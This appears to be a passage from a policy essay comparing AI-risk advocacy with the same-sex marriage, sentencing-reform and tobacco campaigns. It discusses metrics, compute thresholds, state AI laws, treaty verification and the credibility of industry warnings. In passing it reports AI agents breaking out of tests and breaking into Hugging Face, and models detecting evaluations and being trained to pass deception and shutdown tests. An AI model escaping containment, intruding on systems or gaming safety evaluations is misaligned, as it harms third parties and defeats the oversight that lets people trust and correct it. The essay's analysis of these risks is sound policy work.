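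After the ballot defeats of 2004, several leading gay rights groups wanted to slow the push for marriage. In June 2005, ten groups agreed on a plan, *Winning Marriage*, drafted mainly by Matt Coles of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). BuzzFeed News' *The 2005 Decision To Go Forward With The Fight For Marriage Equality* (2015) describes it as a compromise. Within 15 to 20 years, the groups hoped to have marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten, more limited protections in another ten, and a friendlier climate in the remaining twenty. Marriage nationwide might follow five years after that.

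Winning marriage nationwide took ten years. The ten states where the drafters planned to win marriage all had it by 2014. Iowa, where they had planned for civil unions, got marriage in 2009. They also expected to have to repeal many of the state bans before asking the federal government for help, but the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in one ruling. The plan was wrong about a good deal, but the errors hardly mattered because everybody still knew what they were trying to win.

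Campaigners also disagreed about when to sue in federal court. The ACLU (2009) warned that suing the federal government before enough states had recognised same-sex couples would probably produce bad rulings and greatly delay same-sex marriage. That same month, Theodore Olson and the Democratic lawyer David Boies announced a federal challenge to California's ban anyway. In 2013 the Supreme Court decided their case on a technicality, which restored same-sex marriage in California but left other states' laws unchanged.

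Freedom to Marry's *The Roadmap to Victory* describes three lines of work: winning more states, raising public support and ending federal discrimination. The campaign set targets for each, such as winning a certain number of states by the end of a given year. It had no formula for how many states would be enough, but it knew that 34 had dropped their bans on interracial marriage before the Supreme Court ended the rest in 1967. By the time of the Court's 2015 ruling, same-sex couples could marry in 37 states.

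This account comes from the people who won, and it probably gives their strategy too much credit. Most of the states that began allowing same-sex marriage after mid-2013 did so because of court rulings, and in many of them the campaign could not have won a vote. Still, a campaigner in 2010 could see from a map how the campaign was going.

### Sentencing had a list

Sentencing reform had no clear end point. Reformers had specific complaints about federal law, and the First Step Act dealt with some of them. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *The First Step Act of 2018* and a review by The Sentencing Project (2023), which campaigns for shorter sentences.

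| Issue | What the Act changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat drug traffickers | Cut the minimum from 20 years to 15 after one earlier conviction, and from life to 25 years after two | People already serving the longer sentences |
| Repeat gun charges | Kept the extra 25 years only for people with an earlier conviction | People already serving the longer sentences |
| Crack cocaine | Let people sentenced before the 2010 reform ask for less time | The 18-to-1 gap between crack and powder |
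| Credits for courses and work | Gave up to 15 days for every 30 days of participation, towards a halfway house or home confinement | People convicted of dozens of listed offences |
| Release for the old and sick | Let prisoners apply to a judge themselves | People who offended before November 1987 |

Each of these changes is a bounded but rather technical demand. Reformers didn't have to invent them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2020), the federal agency that writes sentencing guidelines, notes that it had already made recommendations on all five of the Act's sentencing provisions.

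The law was easier to pass than to carry out. The Sentencing Project found that the Bureau of Prisons was slow to build a tool for calculating the new credits, so some people stayed in prison past the release dates they had earned. At one point the bureau decided not to count credits earned in the last 18 months of a sentence, but it later reversed that decision. More than 28,500 people were waiting for a place in a literacy class. Still, nearly 30,000 people had left prison early under the Act by early 2023.

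The name of the First Step Act implied that more reform would follow. The EQUAL Act, which would have ended the gap between federal sentences for crack and powder cocaine, passed the House by 361 votes to 66 in 2021, but the Senate never voted on it. A campaign with a list of demands can win the easy ones and then find that the politicians who helped think they have done their part.

### Tobacco had a sequence and a number

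Tobacco campaigners made their demands one after another over 45 years, in an order nobody planned. Warning labels and the ban on broadcast advertising came first. From the mid-1980s, as the dangers of second-hand smoke became clearer, campaigners concentrated on states and cities and won smoking bans in workplaces, restaurants and bars, as Friedman describes for History.com. They pushed for higher taxes throughout. In 2009 the federal tax rose from 39 cents a packet to $1.01, and the Food and Drug Administration finally got the authority to regulate tobacco.

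The early victories came with concessions to the industry. The 1965 warning read "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and the same law prohibited any other health warning on packets and blocked warnings in advertisements for three years, according to CDC's *Legislation*. The law that banned cigarette advertising on television and radio also stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, according to *Federal Policy and Legislation*. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled, in the case Rose Cipollone had begun, that this law barred smokers from suing companies for failing to warn them adequately in advertisements.

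The long tobacco campaign stayed on course because the government counted smokers. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) can still compare the latest smoking rate with the 42.4% of 1965, although almost every policy has changed since then. Deaths were the real concern, but lung cancer takes decades to appear, so a campaign that relied on the death rate would not have known for a generation whether it was working. Smoking rates worked as a substitute because the 1964 report and later research had established how much smoking raised the risk of dying.

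Campaigners could also use the count to see when a victory had done little. Before the broadcast ban, stations that carried cigarette advertisements also had to give time to anti-smoking messages. Both mostly disappeared when the ban took effect in 1971, and cigarette consumption per adult, which had been falling, rose for the next few years.

A poor measure can do harm, though. For decades companies sold "light" cigarettes that gave low tar readings in machine tests. Smokers took deeper puffs and smoked more of them, so the lower readings didn't make smoking less dangerous.

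### What AI advocates could count

No published number serves this purpose for AI. Leicht thinks none exists, which is a large part of why he expects a movement to drift. A useful number would have to track the danger, come from somebody the public trusts, and be hard for companies to manipulate.

One candidate is the number of serious incidents, such as an AI agent breaking out of a test. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, and new state laws require some AI companies to report their serious incidents. But the count would rise at first because companies had started reporting. It would also miss a system that behaves well until its first serious failure, which is the case many advocates fear most.

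Researchers could instead publish how often the leading models deceive people or resist being shut down in standard tests. But companies can train models to pass these tests, much as tobacco companies designed light cigarettes to score low on smoking machines. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

A third possibility is to measure precautions by counting how many of the most capable systems were independently tested before anyone inside or outside the company used them. This count is easy to understand and fairly hard to fake. It measures safety only if the tests are good, but counting seat belts had the same limitation before anyone had good crash data. Supporters could at least see whether companies were doing more or less than the year before.

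### What AI advocates have asked for

In March 2023, a letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The demand was easy to state and had a clear deadline, but it was addressed mainly to competing companies, none of which could pause on behalf of the others. Six months later, no leading laboratory had paused.

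Experts in Washington and Brussels preferred thresholds based on computing power. A rough rule for the amount of arithmetic needed to train a language model is:

*operations = 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on the model's developer.

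A threshold is precise, which is useful to a regulator, but a capable model can fall below it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that used 37 billion parameters at a time and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold, yet V3 rivalled leading American models of the time. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold, but Leicht argues that a campaign built around the old number would find that harder.

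In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much larger demand. Its new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 proposed a version of this prohibition.

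The prohibition on superintelligence avoids tying the campaign to any technical number, but somebody would still have to decide which projects it covers. Anyone can tell whether a state lets same-sex couples marry, but superintelligence is a level of ability that nobody has reached, and a company can say, perhaps sincerely, that it is only building a better assistant. A workable law would need to prohibit something measurable well short of superintelligence, so the campaign would again depend on a technical threshold.

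### The state laws

Legislators have mostly granted much smaller requests. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Its successor, SB 53, instead requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.

New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause, the only part that could have stopped a dangerous product, was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Its loss got little attention outside the field, whereas marriage campaigners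 would probably have objected publicly if a bill had lost the word "marriage".

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits to this approach. An audit can establish whether a company kept its promises, but it can't make up for promises that were too weak. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. An early version gave certified developers some protection against later lawsuits over harm. Tobacco companies got similar protection partly through luck and litigation, whereas this bill offered it in advance as an incentive. That could work if the certification standards are demanding. Otherwise, a company might use its certificate to escape liability for a disaster.

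The federal government could also block state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could go further and pass a mild national law that overrides stronger state ones, as it did with cigarette advertising. Advocates might then have to decide whether to accept it.

| Demand | Can advocates state it in a sentence? | Can an identifiable authority grant it? | Can everyone see it has happened? |
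|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023) | Yes | Weakly: competing companies would have to act together, or governments force them to | Partly: releases are public, but training isn't |
| Training-compute threshold | Yes, for specialists | Yes, for rules within one jurisdiction | Partly: regulators depend on companies' reports |
| Prohibition on superintelligence (2025) | Yes | Only several governments together, to be effective | No: there is no agreed line to watch |
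| State audit and reporting rules (2025–26) | Roughly | Yes, a state legislature and governor | The law, yes; any reduction in risk, no |

Campaigners on AI catastrophe have to choose between the demands that would do most to prevent it, which are the hardest to win, and the easiest demands, which are difficult to get excited about. Marriage campaigners never faced quite that choice, because a marriage licence in Massachusetts was a complete example of what they wanted. An AI reporting rule in New York is more like a hate-crimes law in 1995, useful in itself and possibly a step towards something bigger.

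### One state could marry people alone

A same-sex couple who married in Boston in 2004 lacked federal recognition, which mattered a great deal, but they were married under Massachusetts law and no other state could undo that. A ban on smoking in one state's restaurants likewise takes effect there whether or not other states pass one. Campaigners could therefore start wherever they were strongest, and each success gave the next state evidence that the change would not cause serious harm.

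A halt to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, would fully protect people only if every country able to build these systems stopped. If only the United States halted, the immediate danger would probably fall, since many of the leading companies are American. But companies elsewhere could catch up, and American politicians would face constant pressure to end the halt. Trump's argument about China is a real difficulty for advocates, even if he exaggerates it. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s made an equally simple demand that also needed a rival's consent.

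Each country would therefore need to know that the others were complying. Advocates have some reason to hope this is possible, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could in principle track the chips from the factory and check what they were being used for in large data centres.

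In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice manages perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them, the largest cluster that would escape monitoring, would need roughly five years to complete a banned run. To finish sooner, a cheat would have to hide many more chips or spread them over many sites.

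The weakness of these limits is that they would have to tighten over time, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research too, but research is much harder to inspect than a building. They also ask governments to accept a degree of intrusion that few have allowed except over nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported, but discussing incidents is much less intrusive than admitting inspectors.

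### A lost vote could be fought again

Wolfson told discouraged supporters in 2004 to "lose forward", meaning to use each defeat to win people over for the next fight. In Maine, for example, voters reversed their 2009 decision three years later. After defeats in New York, New Jersey and Maine, Wolfson insisted that the fight in those states was not over, according to EDGE Media Network's *Freedom to Marry's Wolfson Reflects on a Year of Victories & Defeats*. All three states allowed same-sex marriage within four years.

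Some defeats did more harm. The Supreme Court had upheld laws against gay sex in 1986 and did not overturn that ruling for 17 years, which helps explain the ACLU's caution about lawsuits. People also died before they could marry, but campaigners could always try again.

An AI campaign can lose votes and try again too. What it can't survive is the catastrophe. Suppose that a campaign has a fixed chance *p* of winning each year, that winning ends the danger, and that in any year when it doesn't win there is a chance *h* of catastrophe. Its chance of winning before the catastrophe is then:

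*p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × h)*

The figures below are invented, but they show why the old argument about civil unions is harder for AI advocates.

| Situation | Yearly chance of winning | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of winning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign that can always try again | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| No partial measures | 10% | 5% | 69% |
| A partial law halves the danger | 10% | 2.5% | 82% |
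| The same law also halves the campaign's momentum | 5% | 2.5% | 68% |

A partial law that reduces the danger gives this campaign more time, which matters more here than it did in Wolfson's. If the same law persuades everyone that the problem is under control, the benefit disappears. If it doesn't reduce the danger but still halves the momentum, the chance drops to about 51%. Advocates who reject every compromise and those who accept every one are both betting on how a partial law would affect the danger and the momentum, usually without saying so.

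If someone thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely in the next few decades, the difference from the marriage campaign mostly disappears, and patient work on small laws looks sensible. A twenty-year plan is of little use to someone who expects catastrophe within five years.

### Data centres as a test

The campaign against data centres has nearly everything that AI catastrophe advocacy lacks. Its opponent is a developer seeking planning permission. The people affected live nearby and worry about water, noise and electricity bills. They want the county to refuse permission, and if it does, everyone can see that the data centre was not built.

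Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it, counted 142 groups in 24 states between May 2024 and March 2025. They had helped block $18 billion of projects and delay another $46 billion. By the spring of 2026 there were more than 800 groups in 49 states. Opponents stalled more than $156 billion of construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These totals may overstate the opposition's effect, because a delayed project may still go ahead and developers sometimes announce more than they intend to build. But a petition with about 1,800 signatures was enough to stop a project in one small Pennsylvania town, while PauseAI's London march drew only about 300 people.

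A bounded demand seems to help people organise and win, including on an issue connected to AI, but this doesn't show that such wins make a catastrophe less likely.

The protests against data centres probably have little direct effect. A developer who loses in one county can apply in the next, and many data centres only store photographs and run office software. Even a permanent loss of capacity causes a short delay if the industry's computing power doubles every year. Having 10% less than planned would put it about eight weeks behind schedule, and having 20% less would put it about four months behind. That time could matter if somebody used it to pass a law or solve a technical problem, but the protests don't ensure that anyone will.

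They might even make an international agreement harder, because inspectors could more easily monitor a few enormous sites in countries that had signed than many smaller sites, or sites that had moved to a country that hadn't. But scarce and expensive computing power would slow every company at once, which the 2023 letter failed to do. Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on new data centres, and a measure on that scale could noticeably slow American companies' training of new systems.

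But the residents may not want that. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres wouldn't raise other customers' bills. If companies also use less water and build further from houses, they will have met most of the complaints without accepting any limits on the AI they train there.

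## When the industry both warns and resists

Sceptics of the comparison also say that older industries simply fought back, so insiders who told the truth had to break with their employers. AI executives, by contrast, describe the danger themselves and keep building AI. Of the three model campaigns, only tobacco control faced a large industry, and its history fits the sceptics' description of older industries until about 1996.

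### Tobacco companies broke ranks too

In April 1994, seven tobacco executives, including the chief executive of Brown & Williamson, denied under oath that nicotine was addictive. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that worked for Brown & Williamson, had already copied thousands of pages suggesting that the company knew it was. The company's top lawyer had written in a 1963 memo that "nicotine is addictive". Newspapers were quoting the documents within weeks of the hearing.

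Jeffrey Wigand ran research at Brown & Williamson until the company fired him in 1993. Two years later he told the television programme *60 Minutes*, and then lawyers for the state of Mississippi, that the company knew nicotine was addictive and that its chief executive had lied to Congress. The company sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement and circulated a 500-page file attacking his character. Wigand had already lost his $300,000 salary, but speaking put his severance terms at risk. He ended up teaching in a high school for about a tenth of his old pay. He gave a costly warning, meaning one that makes the speaker give up something of value. The leaked documents supported him, though a fired employee might well bear a grudge.

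The industry split in March 1996, when Liggett, a cigarette maker with about 2% of the market, settled with five states. A year later it settled with 22, admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and agreed to hand over internal documents. The other companies went to court to stop it. Liggett's owner, Bennett LeBow, had sound business reasons for making these admissions. One large verdict could have bankrupted the company, and in 1996 he was also trying to win control of RJR Nabisco, whose shareholders were tired of lawsuits. Liggett went on selling cigarettes, and the national settlement of 1998 excused it from annual payments as long as its market share stayed near its old level, which gave it a cost advantage over its rivals.

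Philip Morris acted later but had more influence. In 1999 it acknowledged the medical consensus that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and it soon began asking for federal regulation. It supported the law that Congress passed in 2009. Philip Morris sold about half the cigarettes in the country, and rivals, who called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", complained that its limits on advertising and new products would preserve Marlboro's lead.

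The rivals were probably right about the company's motive, but health groups still got a regulator they had wanted for decades. The states gained just as much from LeBow, since they got the documents whether or not he was sorry.

### The July letter

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that once AI systems can do AI research, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

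The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One early version had 1,171 signatures, and the count later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The letter asks for a way to slow automated research but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. That helped people with very different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that people must slow a "deadly race" in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather people had a plan than panicked.

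Signing the letter was also safe. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea of pacing in statements to CNN, while Meta declined to comment. Two years earlier, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill.

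Employees of AI companies can now warn of catastrophe under their own names, which is good news for advocates. But a signature reveals less about an employee when the boss approves of the statement, and may have signed it too, than when signing could get the employee fired.

The letter may be more useful inside the industry than outside it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Leaders who fear their company would be the only one to slow down can see from the letter that senior people at rival companies also want the option of slowing down.

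### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei (2026) went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators inside each company, with the same sort of access as employees
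- common safety standards, and limits on the rate of progress, agreed among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including ways to check compliance

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators whether or not anyone else did. Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Nobody, in his view, would have known what to do with the extra time. PauseAI might reply that the time could have been used to write treaties.

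Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Amodei wanted relief from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate, while Altman saw no need to wait for it, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but warned against leaving a few companies in control of AI.

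Governments were less keen. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

### Money and broken promises

Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

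The change is consistent with the July letter's argument that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. But it also meant that later warnings had fewer consequences for Anthropic. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it admitted that it couldn't make a model safe, whereas now it can admit this and continue, provided that someone else is close behind.

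Industry money also goes to both sides of AI politics. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, wants one national standard instead of differing state laws. Its largest backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards, in February 2026, the same month it dropped its pledge.

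Some AI companies and executives both warn about the technology and resist regulation. The Hindustan Times reported that 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in July urging the government not to regulate in ways that would "drive innovation overseas". Meta's chief scientist signed the letter on pacing the same month. In November, Brockman joined Altman in proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Brockman has also paid for a campaign against the author of a fairly mild safety law.

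Tobacco executives never sent quite such mixed messages, though LeBow came close. For campaigners, the practical difference is that voters who saw Philip Morris's name on an advertisement had a fair idea of what the company wanted, while voters who see that an AI company paid for one would have to look up which company, and perhaps which executive, to know the same.

### The charge that warnings are advertising

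Many critics think the warnings serve the companies that make them. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2026) gives an economic version of this argument. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so when one company releases a better model, its rivals lose customers overnight, and they all have to keep spending. He argues that they would be better off agreeing to stop, but such a pact would break antitrust law and leave the market to cheap Chinese models. Fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to permit the pact and keep the Chinese models out. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, Doctorow also suspects that talk of the end of the world helps companies look "disruptive" to investors.

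John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI has run the same messaging campaign since it announced its GPT-2 model in 2019. He argues that by calling its technology dangerous, the company implies that it is powerful, worth investing in and entitled to special treatment from regulators. He was talking about OpenAI's account of the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in is not his best example, because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive also thanked a Chinese developer, whose model he called "a key part of our defense", and OpenAI is very unlikely to have planned that as publicity.

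Doctorow's theory fits some of Amodei's requests, including help with antitrust law and controls on chip exports to China. But someone who sincerely wanted rival companies to slow down together would need the same antitrust relief, so an observer can't infer from that request whether Amodei is cynical or sincere.

The companies' behaviour on actual bills is more informative. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This suggests the charge fits some companies better than others. In November 2026 Amodei also argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company that only wanted to avoid regulatory trouble would presumably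 prefer a weak national law that overrode the states.

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Whether or not Amodei is sincere, the companies in front have the most to gain from a rule that slows everyone. That is a strong objection to letting Anthropic write the rules, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

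In *We've been here before!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest compares AI companies directly to tobacco companies. She argues that both have knowingly misled the public and funded research in ways that create conflicts of interest. One of her examples is a public relations campaign that Philip Morris ran in the 1990s to cast doubt on evidence that environmental toxins cause disease.

Her comparison works better for present harms than for catastrophe. Tobacco companies denied that their product killed people, and OpenAI likewise denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. But AI companies warn openly about extinction, whereas tobacco companies denied the danger of their product. A company could exaggerate a distant danger while playing down one that a court might make it pay for, so advocates shouldn't assume that an industry that is frank about extinction will be honest about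 present harms.

### What a warning costs the speaker

The odds formula that explains why unlikely allies are persuasive also shows how much the speaker's motives matter. Suppose again that a listener gives a claim a 25% chance of being true. The probabilities below are invented.

| Speaker | Gives the warning if it is true | Gives it if it is false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
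| Executive who gains from seeming powerful | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Person who gives up equity to speak | 0.2 | 0.03 | 6.7 | 69% |
| Same person, if sincere mistakes are common | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 40% |

The executive is three times as likely as the other insider to give the warning when it is true, but he is much less persuasive because he would often give it even if it were false. The last row shows that sacrifice is evidence only that people mean what they say. Someone who has spent three years among colleagues who all expect disaster may be sincere but wrong.

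Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation brought PauseAI so many volunteers, is the best-known recent case. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had given up his equity to leave, but none of it had vested. Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before their shares vest, and he left after four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He gave up a good deal by not waiting two more months, but he still has a financial stake in the industry. He holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

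Coxon answered the charge of advertising by saying that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express more fear in private, according to Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*. If that is true, the public warnings understate what insiders believe, which would be unusual for advertising. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

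Wigand described things he had seen, and documents backed him up. Coxon, by contrast, said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to win would lead to. His warning is mainly a forecast, so the public has to rely on his judgement far more than it had to rely on Wigand's.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, believing that this would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares, but the relevant evidence is what he expected to lose when he refused. Jan Leike also resigned from OpenAI that spring, complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products, but he joined Anthropic within weeks, and resigning is a much smaller sacrifice when a rival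 is hiring.

Insiders who stay are also evidence, against the claim. In the second row of the table, insiders give up their equity with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.03 if it is false, so they stay with probability 0.8 or 0.97. Each one who stays multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 0.82. If one person resigns, ten colleagues stay and all eleven decide independently, belief in the claim is about 24%, roughly where it began.

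Colleagues don't decide independently, however. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the danger but think somebody less careful will build the technology if they don't. If that belief is common, a listener may learn little more from ten people staying than from one. The belief is also convenient for anyone with valuable shares, and a listener who notices this may discount everyone who holds it.

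### Whether a company can give a costly warning

Anthropic says it has also given something up. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He said Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help make future models more capable. He argued that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

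Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises several doubts about the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original start date, and Anthropic will decide for itself when the work is good enough to resume. Its new products came out as usual. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for only 11 days, rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

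Tech Trenches also found the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in October, among the risks listed in the document it filed before selling shares. False statements in such a filing can lead to legal trouble, so it deserves more trust than an essay. Like the tobacco documents, it was written for readers other than the general public. The filing also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress and reduce its revenue, which suggests the company regards them as a cost.

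Amodei is an awkward ally for many advocates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without really arguing for it. A campaign for audits can quote Amodei with confidence, but if PauseAI quotes him on the danger, its opponents can reply that he rejects a pause.

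### Which messengers people believe

The public may not make such fine distinctions between speakers. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held dial tests, in which people turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to a script. Conservative and liberal men and women were tested in separate groups. The July script gave the worries of Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found that fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Including Musk evidently wasn't enough to win conservatives over, although he had spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024.

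For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

The improvement is encouraging but hard to interpret. It came from focus groups, and the summary doesn't give the number of participants. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is "dehumanizing", which scored much better, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. A fair test would show some people a script with the executives and others the same script with the incident instead.

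A larger experiment suggests that the messenger can matter very little. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text about AI's effects on the environment. The text was positive or negative, and came from a scientist or a news outlet. People then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100.

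| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up 20.4 points | Up 20.7 points |
| Negative | Down 28.4 points | Down 30.4 points |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the content of a message made a large difference, while its source affected only one of the outcomes they measured, which was how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With so many outcomes, that one result could easily be due to chance.

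The experiment doesn't show that people would ignore who is warning them about catastrophe. Its subject was energy use, and neither messenger was obviously speaking against their own interests. Both versions also rested on much the same authority, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings.

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) describes an older experiment that comes closer to the question. Students read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor discussed the power of the courts. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more. Readers evidently noticed that he was arguing against his own interest.

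No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same AI warning when it is credited to a serving executive, a former employee who kept his shares, or one who gave them up. If the last speaker did much better, advocates would have reason to fund legal help and living costs for people who want to leave AI companies and speak out. For now, advocates have slightly better grounds for describing what happened at Hugging Face than for quoting Sam Altman about it, particularly to conservatives.

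## Campaigns that resemble AI advocacy more closely

A fourth answer to whether the lessons transfer is that tobacco, sentencing and marriage may be the wrong campaigns to study. AI advocates should instead learn from disputes over harms that were mostly forecasts, that only specialists could assess, and that no country could prevent alone. Few campaigns fit that description completely, but those over genetically modified (GM) crops, nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and climate change each fit much of it.

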